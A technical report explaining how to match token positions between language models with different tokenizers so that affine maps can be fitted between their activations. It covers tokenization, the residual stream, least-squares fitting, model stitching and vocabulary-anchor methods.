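# Pairing token positions between language models with different tokenizers

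## Background: tokens, activations and affine maps between models

Pairing token positions means deciding which internal state of one language model corresponds to which internal state of another when the two models split the same text into different tokens. The problem comes up when someone wants to translate between the models' internal states, for instance to measure how similar the models are, or to reuse on one model an analysis tool that took a lot of computing to build on the other. The translation is usually an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Fitting it requires many matched pairs of vectors, one from each model. If both models split text the same way, the vectors can be matched by position. Models from different makers usually split text differently, so someone has to choose a matching rule, and a bad rule gives a bad translation.

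### Tokens and tokenizers

Before a language model runs, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which range from a single byte to a long word, and replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each number and works only with vectors from there on.

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE builds a vocabulary by starting from single bytes or characters, merging the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a training corpus into a new token, and repeating until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Suppose the corpus is "able cable table". The pairs a-b, b-l and l-e each occur three times. If BPE merges a-b first, it creates "ab", then "abl", then "able". If training stops there, the tokenizer splits the unseen word "stable" into "s", "t" and "able", because it applies its merges to new text in the order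 it learned them. A tokenizer trained on a different corpus learns different merges and will often split the same word in different places.

Before merging, most tokenizers also split the text by hand-written rules, typically at spaces and at transitions between letters, digits and punctuation. Merges never cross these splits. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) presents fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, and its inventory of those tokenizers is a good guide to how much tokenizer designs vary.

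Tokenizers differ most visibly in vocabulary size. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, Llama 3.2 has 128,256, Qwen3 has 151,646 and Gemma 2 has about 256,000. A larger vocabulary holds more rare words as single tokens, though size alone does not determine which ones. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), for example, describes starting from OpenAI's cl100k_base vocabulary and adding common Chinese characters and words.

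Tokenizers split numbers by hand-written rules, so their disagreements here are systematic. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 give every digit its own token. Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o first split a number into groups of up to three digits, so "1337" becomes "133" and "7", where Qwen3 has four tokens. Digits are also common. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran the tokenizer of the newer Qwen3.8 over public text and found that single digits made up 4.7% of all tokens on English web pages and 14.9% in mathematical text.

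How a tokenizer handles spaces affects where its tokens end. In the models most relevant to this report, a space belongs to the word after it, so the second token of "The result" is " result", with the space in front, and the first token ends right after the "e". Tokenizers differ much more in how they handle runs of spaces, such as the indentation in code. GPT-2 uses one token for each space, while Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 have learned tokens for runs of various lengths. The older multilingual tokenizers mBERT and XGLM shrink any run to a single space, so their tokens no longer spell out the original text, and counting characters in them gives wrong positions in that text.

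The last difference is that some tokens contain only part of a character. Computers store text as bytes, almost always in the UTF-8 encoding, which uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and up to four for other characters. A tokenizer that merges bytes can therefore split a character between tokens. Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, show this on the opening of the Rigveda in Devanagari script. The first letter is three bytes long, and cl100k_base puts two of them into one token and the third into the next. Such fragments are a by-product of BPE, which keeps its intermediate merges (Land and Bartolo, 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*), just as the toy vocabulary above keeps "ab" and "abl". Gemma and the first two Llama generations allow only whole characters in ordinary tokens and use single-byte tokens for characters missing from the vocabulary.

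How often a token holds only a single byte of a longer character depends on both the language and the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues found that with Qwen3.8, such tokens made up 0.003% of tokens in Russian text, 0.44% on Chinese web pages and 45% in Amharic. In Hebrew, they made up 0.22% with Qwen3.8, 12% with MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and 44% with MiniCPM5-2B. So a rule for pairing positions can work almost perfectly on English and still have to handle Hebrew text that one tokenizer splits into words and the other splits largely into single bytes.

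### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Once the text is a list of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, a transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) keeps one running vector for each position. It starts as the vector looked up for the token. The model then consists of a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models, and each layer reads the running vectors and adds something to them:

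$$h_i^{\ell+1} = h_i^{\ell} + f_\ell(h_1^{\ell}, \dots, h_i^{\ell})$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes. The sequence of these vectors at a position is the residual stream, and each vector is an activation. The model predicts token $i+1$ from the last layer's output at position $i$.

The function $f_\ell$ takes only the tokens up to position $i$ as input, so the activation at $i$ depends on that token and all the tokens before it, but on none after it. For example, the vector at " result" in "The unbelievable result" can contain information about "The unbelievable" as well as the word "result".

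Each model's activation vectors have a fixed length, 4,096 numbers for Qwen3.5-9B and 5,120 for Qwen3.8-27B. A given coordinate, such as the 17th, has no shared meaning across models, so comparing their activations requires a map.

### Fitting an affine map

Call the model to map from the source and the model to map to the target. Fix a layer in each. Let $x_i$ be a source activation with $d_s$ coordinates and $y_i$ the target activation that belongs with it, with $d_t$ coordinates. An affine map sends $x$ to $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a $d_t \times d_s$ matrix and $b$ a vector. The standard way to choose them is least squares:

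$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i + b - y_i \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \bar y - W \bar x$, where the bars are averages over the $N$ pairs. So the best map always sends the average source activation to the average target activation. For $W$, write

$$S_{xx} = \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(x_i - \bar x)^\top, \qquad S_{yx} = \sum_i (y_i - \bar y)(x_i - \bar x)^\top$$

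and the solution is $W = S_{yx} S_{xx}^{-1}$, provided the inverse exists.

It often doesn't, or is numerically useless. A map from Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.8-27B has about 21 million entries in $W$, and some directions in activation space barely vary at all, so that the fit can put enormous weights on them at almost no cost. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the size of $W$:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i + b - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2, \qquad W = S_{yx}(S_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

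The last factor in the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of $W$, and $\lambda > 0$ sets how much it counts. The usual score for the result is the variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert W x_i + b - y_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y \rVert^2}$$

computed on pairs that played no part in the fit. It is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average.

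These formulas require the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ to be chosen in advance. Matching the same source and target activations differently, still one to one, changes $S_{yx}$ but leaves $\bar x$, $\bar y$ and $S_{xx}$ the same. The fit's only information about how one model relates to the other is therefore in $S_{yx}$. Least squares returns a $W$ for any pairing, with no warning if the pairing is wrong.

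### Affine maps between language models in practice

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that such maps work. Stitching means running the first layers of one model, mapping the activations, and running the later layers of a second model on the result. The paper uses one map from the residual stream of a smaller model to that of a larger one, and another in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues fitted both at once by gradient descent on the squared error, with an extra term that pushes each map to undo the other. They used 180,000 samples of web text. A full run covers about 200 million token positions, and each supplies a pair, which is too many to check by hand.

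To test the maps, they compared the stitched model's next-token loss (roughly, how badly it predicts the text) with that of each model on its own.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

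Chen and colleagues interpret these numbers as a bottleneck, where the weaker model limits the stitched one. That fits the stitch from GPT-2 small into medium very well (3.08 against 3.07). The other five stitched models do worse than either of the models they combine, so the map itself must be losing something. The pairing in these experiments was exact, which means an affine map between closely related models can reduce performance even with perfect pairs.

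The maps can also transfer a sparse autoencoder from the small model to the large one. A sparse autoencoder helps interpret activations by rewriting each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and training one takes a lot of computation. Because the maps are affine, mapping an activation down, applying the small model's autoencoder and mapping the result back up is equivalent to applying a single new autoencoder to the large model, which requires no training. Without further training, this autoencoder is mediocre. Between the Gemma models, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. It works much better as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, it cut the computation needed to reach high accuracy by 30 to 50%, even after counting the computation used to fit the map.

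They also transferred probes, which are linear classifiers that predict some property from an activation, and steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream to change the output in a chosen way. A probe transferred from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering vectors transferred inconsistently. A vector for "answer in German", transferred from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, produced German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the larger model's own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%.

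### Why a shared tokenizer settles the pairing

In all three of these pairs, both models use the same tokenizer, which Chen and colleagues list among the limitations of their work. A shared tokenizer removes the pairing problem because both models receive the same token list $t_1, \dots, t_n$. Each model therefore has exactly $n$ activations per layer, and at position $i$ both have processed the same text, so the pair is $(x_i, y_i)$. Chen and colleagues define their loss function for a single token $t$ that is fed to both models, with no pairing step. Their only precaution was to leave out special tokens, which the tokenizer adds and which stand for no text.

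Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, fit linear maps between two models' keys and values, the vectors that a transformer stores for each token so that later positions can use them. Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, point out that this method was evaluated only within model families that share a tokenizer.

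Model family is only a rough guide to whether two models share a tokenizer. Llama replaced its tokenizer between its second and third generations. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) notes that Llama 3.2 1B and SmolLM3 3B share a tokenizer, although they come from different makers. Same-position pairing is therefore exact between them.

Most pairs of models from different makers have different tokenizers. In *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, Tedeschini set out to extend Chen and colleagues' stitching to Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, but found that one tokenizer may keep "sunglasses" whole while another splits it into "sun" and "glasses".

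Yun and colleagues give a small example using the sentence "The unbelievable result.", which is 24 characters long, including spaces and the full stop. The two models are Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Ministral-3, a family of small models from the French company Mistral.

| Character | Qwen3 token ending there | Ministral-3 token ending there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | "The" | "The" |
| 9 | none | " unbel" |
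| 12 | none | "iev" |
| 16 | " unbelievable" | "able" |
| 23 | " result" | " result" |
| 24 | "." | "." |

Qwen3's vocabulary contains " unbelievable" as one token, while Ministral-3 splits it into three, so at each layer Qwen3 has four activations for this sentence and Ministral-3 has six. The sum in the least-squares problem needs a single index over both sets of activations, but matching them by list position would pair Qwen3's " result" with Ministral-3's "iev". Reordering the activations would not fix this, because Ministral-3 has activations after " unbel" and after "iev", where Qwen3 has none. Qwen3 goes from having read "The" to having read "The unbelievable" in one step.

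## What makes two token positions correspond

Any pairing rule relies on some criterion for when two positions correspond. Four are plausible:

- Same index: both tokens are the $i$-th in their model's list.
- Same token string: both tokens have the same spelling and cover the same stretch of text.
- Same stretch of text: a token or run of tokens in one model covers exactly the characters that a token or run covers in the other.
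- Same end of prefix: both tokens end at the same offset, so both models have read the same text from the beginning up to that point.

They give four different results for "The unbelievable result.":

| Criterion | Qwen3 tokens with their Ministral-3 partners | Tokens without a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Same index | "The" with "The", " unbelievable" with " unbel", " result" with "iev", "." with "able" | " result" and "." in Ministral-3 |
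| Same token string | "The", " result" and ".", each with its twin | " unbelievable" in Qwen3; " unbel", "iev" and "able" in Ministral-3 |
| Same stretch of text | the same three, and " unbelievable" with " unbel" + "iev" + "able" | none |
| Same end of prefix | the same three, and " unbelievable" with "able" | " unbel" and "iev" in Ministral-3 |

The string criterion requires two tokens to cover the same stretch of text, because a string like "the" can occur dozens of times on a page. Tokens that cover the same stretch end at the same offset, so every match by string is also a match by prefix. In the example, the string, stretch and prefix criteria give the same matches for "The", " result" and ".", and differ only on " unbelievable".

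The stretch criterion matches one activation with three, so it also needs a rule for reducing three vectors to one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) faced this problem in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. Where one tokenizer has "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", they add tokens to the shorter side until the text matches. They then keep only the activation at the last token on each side, "with the hope" that it captures the context of the whole run. This makes the stretch criterion select the same pairs as the prefix criterion.

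### Same-index pairing

Same-index pairing results from applying a method designed for a shared tokenizer, unchanged, to models with different tokenizers. Yun and colleagues therefore use it as a control, and it performs very badly.

In the example, the pairing is wrong from the second token on. Qwen3's first two tokens cover "The unbelievable", while Ministral-3's cover only "The unbel". Yun and colleagues measure this error as the average distance, in characters, between the ends of paired tokens. With Ministral-3 as the source and Qwen3 as the target, the four distances are 0, 7, 11 and 8, which average 6.5 characters in a 24-character sentence.

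Longer texts make it worse. If the source's tokens average $c_s$ characters and the target's average $c_t$, the $i$-th tokens end near characters $i c_s$ and $i c_t$, so the gap between them is about

$$i \, |c_s - c_t|$$

If two tokenizers average 4.4 and 4.5 characters per token, their 1,000th tokens end about 100 characters apart, more than a dozen English words. Even with equal averages the gap would vary, because pairing by index does not realign the two lists. Yun and colleagues tested 48 documents cut to 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000 characters and found that the error grew with length.

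### The argument from identical prefixes

Yun and colleagues favour the prefix criterion, on the grounds that the two activations then sit at the end of the same text. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position.
2. Joined together, those tokens spell out the text up to the offset where the last of them ends.
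3. So at a shared boundary, the activations of both models depend on the same text.
4. So the two activations are comparable, and a map between them can fit.

The design of these models guarantees the first step. The second step fails for tokenizers that discard part of the text, such as those that collapse runs of spaces. Special tokens need separate handling.

The third step is nearly right. An activation depends on tokens, and a list of tokens contains the text plus the places where the tokenizer cut it. Those cuts can give away something about the text still to come. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a tokenizer that always takes the longest token available and has "A", "AA" and "B" in its vocabulary. If a single "A" were followed by another, the tokenizer would have produced "AA", so after the token "A" the next character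 has to be "B". The text "A" alone implies nothing of the kind. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) turns this into a definition. Tokenization bias occurs when

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \neq P(x_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

where the $x$'s are the bytes of the text and the $t$'s are the tokens that encode the first $n$ of them. Two models with different tokenizers will usually have different biases at the same boundary.

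The fourth step does not follow from the other three, because two models can read the same text and compute different things from it. Identical prefixes guarantee only that neither model has read text that the other hasn't. A mismatch matters most when the target is ahead. If the target has read "The unbelievable result" and the source has read only "The unbel", the target activation can depend on characters that the source has not received, and no map, affine or otherwise, can supply them except by guessing. If the source is ahead, the map has to discard the extra information. This may be possible, but an affine map can do it only if that information lies in separate directions.

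### Numbers, newlines and split characters

Some kinds of text put the criteria under more strain than "unbelievable" does.

Numbers are the most common case. In "1337", Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 share token boundaries after "133" and after "1337". At the second boundary, both models have read the same characters and both final tokens are "7", but only the Llama activation contains a hint that the number is over. Llama 3.2 groups digits in threes from the left, so a one-digit group can only come at the end of a number, while in Qwen3 another digit may follow the "7". The two models should therefore assign different probabilities to another digit after the same text. Grouping also appears to affect what a model can do with a number, since *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic on large numbers by 33%.

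Newlines cause a different problem. If a newline follows "The unbelievable result.", Llama 3 and Qwen3 can merge the full stop and the newline into one token, which ends at character 25. GPT-2 has separate tokens for them, ending at 24 and 25. The string criterion finds no match. The prefix criterion pairs the merged token with GPT-2's newline. The two tokens look different, but both models have read the same text by that point. Jiralerspong and Bricken skip tokens that consist only of whitespace. If the comparison of the remaining text also ignores whitespace, this rule pairs the merged token with GPT-2's full stop. These tokens look more alike, but GPT-2 has not yet read the newline, so it is likely to predict a continuation of the paragraph while the other model predicts the start of a new one.

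When a tokenizer splits a character between tokens, positions can be matched correctly only if offsets are in bytes. For example, cl100k_base splits the Devanagari letter from the Rigveda into a two-byte token and a one-byte token. A tokenizer that keeps the letter whole shares the boundary after byte 3 but has none after byte 2. With character offsets, both fragments fall within character 1, so a careless rule could pair the whole letter with its first two bytes, which could begin any of 64 characters. Most of the few texts on which Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment failed contained multi-byte characters, such as emoji, curly quotation marks and box-drawing symbols.

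Unmatched token boundaries are normal in some languages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3 needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for the same content in English, and over four times as many for Hindi, although the texts have similar numbers of characters. If Qwen3 were paired with a model whose tokenizer covers Odia well, many Qwen3 tokens would end where the other model has no boundary.

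### Whether the same text gives comparable states

Even at a clean shared boundary, the two models' activations might differ in ways that a map cannot correct for, because the tokens that end there may differ, the models predict from different vocabularies, and the boundary falls at different positions in their token lists.

Before the first layer, the activation is just the vector looked up for the final token, so the prefix argument does not apply. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which tries to predict language-model states from brain recordings, gives the example of "corkscrew". Llama 3.1 splits it into " c", "orks" and "crew", so if the last token is used to represent the word, the word's vector at this stage is just the one for "crew". Similarly, Ministral-3's vector for "able" contains nothing about believing.

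Later layers bring in the preceding tokens. One way to find out how much the cutting still matters is to give one model the same word cut in two ways, which removes all other differences between models. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, did this with 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B has as single tokens. They fed in each word whole and then artificially split in two, and compared the states at the end of the word in the second-to-last layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction. For the fifth of splits with the highest similarity (0.97 on average), the split and the whole word led to the same most likely next token 78% of the time. For the lowest fifth (0.65 on average), that fell to 24%. A word can fall into either group depending on the cut. These are among the most extreme cases:

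| Word | Better split and similarity | Worse split and similarity | Most likely next token: whole, better, worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| " shown" | " sh" + "own", 0.96 | " show" + "n", 0.29 | "in", "in", "ights" |
| " cried" | " c" + "ried", 0.92 | " cr" + "ied", 0.29 | "out", "out", "ie" |
| " median" | " med" + "ian", 0.92 | " media" + "n", 0.26 | "household", "et", "ation" |

In the worse split of " shown", the model seems to treat the "n" as the start of a new word and completes it as "nights". So the same model can be in very different states after processing the same text, and identical prefixes alone do not make activations comparable.

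This test is probably harsher than the situation it stands in for, though. Llama 2 never encounters " show" + "n" in ordinary training, because its tokenizer always produces " shown". Ministral-3 always splits "unbelievable" into the same three tokens, so it has had plenty of opportunity to learn what they mean together. Busigin and Pinter could not test words that a tokenizer always splits, because those have no single-token version to compare with.

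The same caveat applies to experiments on whole texts with unusual cuts. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, re-cut benchmark questions at random in 27 languages without changing a character. Performance dropped by 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B, relative to the normal tokenization. With every character as its own token, the drops were 41%, 16% and 21%. English held up better than most languages. *Broken Tokens?* reports that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, understand oddly cut text but treat it as if it contained spelling mistakes, and then imitate the mistakes. Their states must therefore contain something about the cuts as well as the text, which matters for anyone who fits maps between base models.

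The second reason for a difference is that each model has to predict its own next token. Before the number 1337, Llama 3.2 has to spread probability over a thousand three-digit tokens, as well as the shorter ones, and Qwen3 only over ten digits. States that encode these two predictions will not contain quite the same information, even if both models expect the same number. This mostly affects the last layers. Across the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the similarity of two states predicted the similarity of the models' next-token predictions best near the second-to-last layer and much less well in the last one. For the same reason, the EEG study took its states from layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers.

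The third reason is that the token's position differs between the models. " result" is the third token in Qwen3 and the fifth in Ministral-3. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for the position number to each token's vector at the start, so the running vector directly contains the count, which depends on how the tokenizer split the preceding text. Most current models, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3, use rotary position embeddings. These affect only attention, the part of a layer that reads from other positions, and depend on the distance between two tokens. The mismatch should matter less in these models, though distances can still differ, as " result" is two tokens from "The" in Qwen3 and four in Ministral-3.

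Pairing works worse at the beginning of a text. Jiralerspong and Bricken found Qwen activations with norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first token, and left out any vector with a norm more than twice the median. If the other model puts a special marker in front of the text, its first real token is in second place and may have an ordinary norm. Pairing the first real tokens of the two models is then useless, even though both models have read exactly the same text.

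### Where a split word comes together

The prefix criterion pairs " unbelievable" with "able", so it works only if Ministral-3's activation at "able" represents the whole word. This is plausible because a left-to-right model may not have enough text to identify a word before its last token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson et al., 2024) points out that a model cannot connect "Space" with Seattle until it has read "Needle", since "Space" could also begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

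Two studies from 2024 established that this happens, mostly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 multi-token words and made nonwords by shuffling their tokens. A simple classifier given only the last token's activation could tell words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. Accuracy was 61% with the second-to-last token of longer words, so most of the information arrives with the last token. They then inserted the last token's activation into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model produced the right multi-token word 64% of the time with activations from layers 5 to 7. The tokenizer itself splits these words, so they are closer to the case of "able" than artificially split words are.

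Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to recover, from the activation at a position, which token was there and which tokens came before. At the last token of a multi-token word or a name, but not at other tokens, the probes could no longer recover this information after the first few layers. Feucht and colleagues interpret this "erasure" as a trace of the model replacing its tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

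Erasure mostly helps pairing, because the property that most distinguishes "able" from " unbelievable" fades. It still leaves an asymmetry if the other model has the word as a single token and so has nothing to erase. Models that erase also keep some information about individual tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that some attention heads copy text token by token while others, working in parallel, copy whole words.

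Newer work has located the process more precisely. Busigin and Pinter took pairs such as " po" + "or" and " err" + "or", where the model reconstructs the first word well and the second badly. They copied the state at the last token from the good run into the bad one, after one layer at a time, and measured how far this moved the late-layer state towards the good run's word. If the copy closes most of the gap, the word was already there at that layer. Counting layers from zero, this is where it first closed 80%:

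| Model | Number of layers | Position encoding | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | rotary | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | rotary | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | rotary | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | rotary | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned | 7 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | learned | 10 |

Of the twelve models, those with rotary embeddings needed 1 to 5 layers and those with learned positions needed 5 to 10. Size and training data did not explain the difference. In Llama 2 7B, attention in layer 1 moves a weak signal about the earlier token to the last one. The feed-forward part of the layer, which works on one position at a time, then combines that signal with the token already there. Longer words take only slightly more layers. Words of three tokens reached 80% at layer 5, and words of six tokens reached it at layer 6. If Ministral-3 behaves like the other rotary models, "able" should represent "unbelievable"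 after roughly half a dozen layers.

The assembly also happens in the middle of words. Qwen3 cuts "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", and Mehta and colleagues could read "Lay" from the activation at "ay" after the first layer and "Layla" from the one at "la" after the fifth. So an activation inside a word represents the part read so far, which fits the prefix criterion well. Ministral-3's activation at " unbel" therefore probably represents "unbel", and Qwen3 has no activation that corresponds to it.

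### Early, middle and late layers

These results suggest that which positions correspond depends on the layer. At the embedding, only pairs with the same token string are comparable. In the next few layers, pairing " unbelievable" with "able" compares a complete word with one the model is still assembling. The middle layers look best. In Llama 2 7B, words and nonwords were easiest to tell apart between about layers 6 and 20, and at layer 15 artificially split words could be recovered from their last token over 80% of the time. In later layers the word becomes harder to recover, which Kaplan and colleagues suggest is because the state shifts towards predicting the next token.

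Two positions that share a boundary may still not correspond well, even in a middle layer. Kaplan and colleagues could not recover 23% of multi-token words from the last token at any layer. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that a model's representation of a name with several tokens may not be coherent or capture its full meaning. Tokenizers split rare words and names the most, so the weaker pairs will be concentrated there.

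The right depth also depends on the model when one tokenizer cuts text very finely. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, fed questions to three models one character at a time and checked how many of the normal tokens they could decode from the activations at each layer. At the best layer, they recovered 96 to 97% for Gemma 2 9B, 51 to 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and 56 to 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma 2 recovered most tokens early, while Llama 3.2 recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest in the middle to late layers. Removing the recovered tokens from the activations reduced accuracy sharply when the removal started in the early layers and hardly at all when it started late, so the models seem to rely on the tokens they recover early. For text that one tokenizer cuts into characters or bytes and the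 other into words, a layer a third of the way up may therefore be deep enough in Gemma 2 but too early in Llama 3.2.

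## Using only tokens that both vocabularies share

The safest positions to pair are anchors, where both tokenizers, run on the same text, produce the same token string with the same start and end offsets. This method pairs the two models' activations at each anchor and discards the rest. For "The unbelievable result.", the anchors are "The", " result" and ".", so the method discards one of Qwen3's four activations and three of Ministral-3's six.

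In return, every remaining pair satisfies the string, stretch and prefix criteria at once, and is usable even at the embedding.

Vocabularies write the space before a word as a visible marker, and the markers differ. Llama 3 and Qwen store " legend" as "Ġlegend", while Gemma stores it as "▁legend". A program that compares these stored entries directly will miss nearly every English word that follows a space. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Alignment*, first convert each token to a key that ignores such conventions and then match the keys one to one. When pairing activations, it is simpler to compare the text that the tokens cover.

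### Pairing vocabularies without any text

Pairing vectors at the embedding layer requires no text, because each vector depends only on its token. Each string that both vocabularies contain gives one pair of vectors, called a vocabulary anchor. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have about 110,000 of these pairs. Every shared string counts once, whereas in running text " the" supplies thousands of pairs and a rare word very few.

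The main use of vocabulary anchors is to move a model to a new tokenizer, for instance so that two models can exchange predictions token by token. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, do this with no training. Call the model that changes tokenizer the base and the model that supplies the new tokenizer the donor. If both have a token, the base keeps its own vector for it. If only the donor has token $t$, the method builds a vector for it:

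1. Among the shared tokens, find the one whose donor vector has the largest inner product, positive or negative, with the donor's vector for $t$.
2. Fit the vector for $t$ as a multiple of that one by least squares, and compute what is left over.
3. Find the shared token that best matches the remainder, refit all the weights together, and repeat until there are $k$ tokens (they recommend 64).
4. Apply the same weights to the base model's vectors for the same tokens.

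Write $p_j$ and $q_j$ for the donor's and the base's vectors for token $j$, $w_j$ for its weight, and $A$ for the chosen set of shared tokens. The new vector $q_t$ then follows from

$$p_t \approx \sum_{j \in A} w_j \, p_j, \qquad q_t = \sum_{j \in A} w_j \, q_j$$

In one example, the Portuguese " várias" ("several") became a weighted sum of eight tokens, from 0.208 times " varias", 0.161 times " varios" and 0.151 times " diversas" down to −0.077 times " Brief".

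The justification is a linear map between the two embedding spaces. If a matrix $U$ takes the donor's vector for every shared token to the base's vector for it, then

$$U p_t \approx \sum_{j \in A} w_j \, U p_j \approx \sum_{j \in A} w_j \, q_j = q_t$$

so the method applies $U$ without ever computing it. For an affine map, the constant vector would carry over correctly only if the weights added up to 1. The method does not enforce this, and in the " várias" example they add up to 0.84.

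Goddard and Fernandes Neto tested the converted models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As a control, they filled the missing vectors with zeros. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| New tokenizer, base model | Test | Original | Sparse combinations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 into Mistral NeMo 12B | MMLU | 64.5 | 62.2 | 58.5 |
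| | GSM8K | 55.9 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 into Llama 3 1B | MMLU | 36.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| | GSM8K | 6.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Mistral NeMo into Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.7 |
| | GSM8K | 82.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |

The combinations clearly help when Mistral NeMo is given Llama 3's tokenizer. They do no better than zeros for the Llama model, because its vocabulary and Qwen's already share almost all the English tokens that MMLU uses.

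Mathematics performance collapses in two of the three cases, and in both the tokenizers split numbers differently. Llama 3 has 1,110 number tokens, while NeMo and Qwen have only the ten digits. Goddard and Fernandes Neto suspect that the combinations distort the vectors of the missing number tokens. That could well be true for NeMo, which needs new vectors for 1,100 of them. It can't explain the collapse in the Llama model, which kept its own vectors for the ten digits because both vocabularies contain them. But numbers now reached the Llama model one digit at a time, whereas in its training a one-digit token always ended the number. This would also explain why the converted models often gave single-digit answers to multi-digit problems. So two models can share a token and still use it differently, and this also applies to anchors in running text.

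### Learned partners for tokens without a twin

Another approach is to pair each unmatched token with a single token in the other vocabulary. *FedMKT* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) picks the token at the smallest edit distance, meaning the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. For example, it pairs Llama 2's "util" with Bloom's "utilize", which is three insertions away. This method can't work between different scripts, and it ignores meaning.

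*TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) matches tokens that occur in similar contexts. It tokenizes the same mixture of multilingual text, code and mathematics, about a billion tokens, with both tokenizers and trains GloVe vectors on the results. GloVe gives similar vectors to tokens that tend to occur near the same other tokens. *TokAlign* matches identical tokens directly and pairs each remaining token with the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Using 300 shared tokens as anchors, and re-expressing every vector by its similarity to them, also improved the results a little.

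Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *TokAlign++*, treat the two vocabularies as two languages and borrow a method for building bilingual dictionaries. It maps both sets of vectors linearly into a common space and looks for nearest neighbours there. To stop a few tokens from becoming the nearest neighbour of everything, they replace cosine similarity with

$$\text{CSLS}(x, y) = 2\cos(x, y) - r_T(x) - r_S(y)$$

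where $r_T(x)$ and $r_S(y)$ are the average similarities of $x$ and $y$ to their ten nearest neighbours in the other vocabulary. A token that is close to everything has a high average and loses score accordingly.

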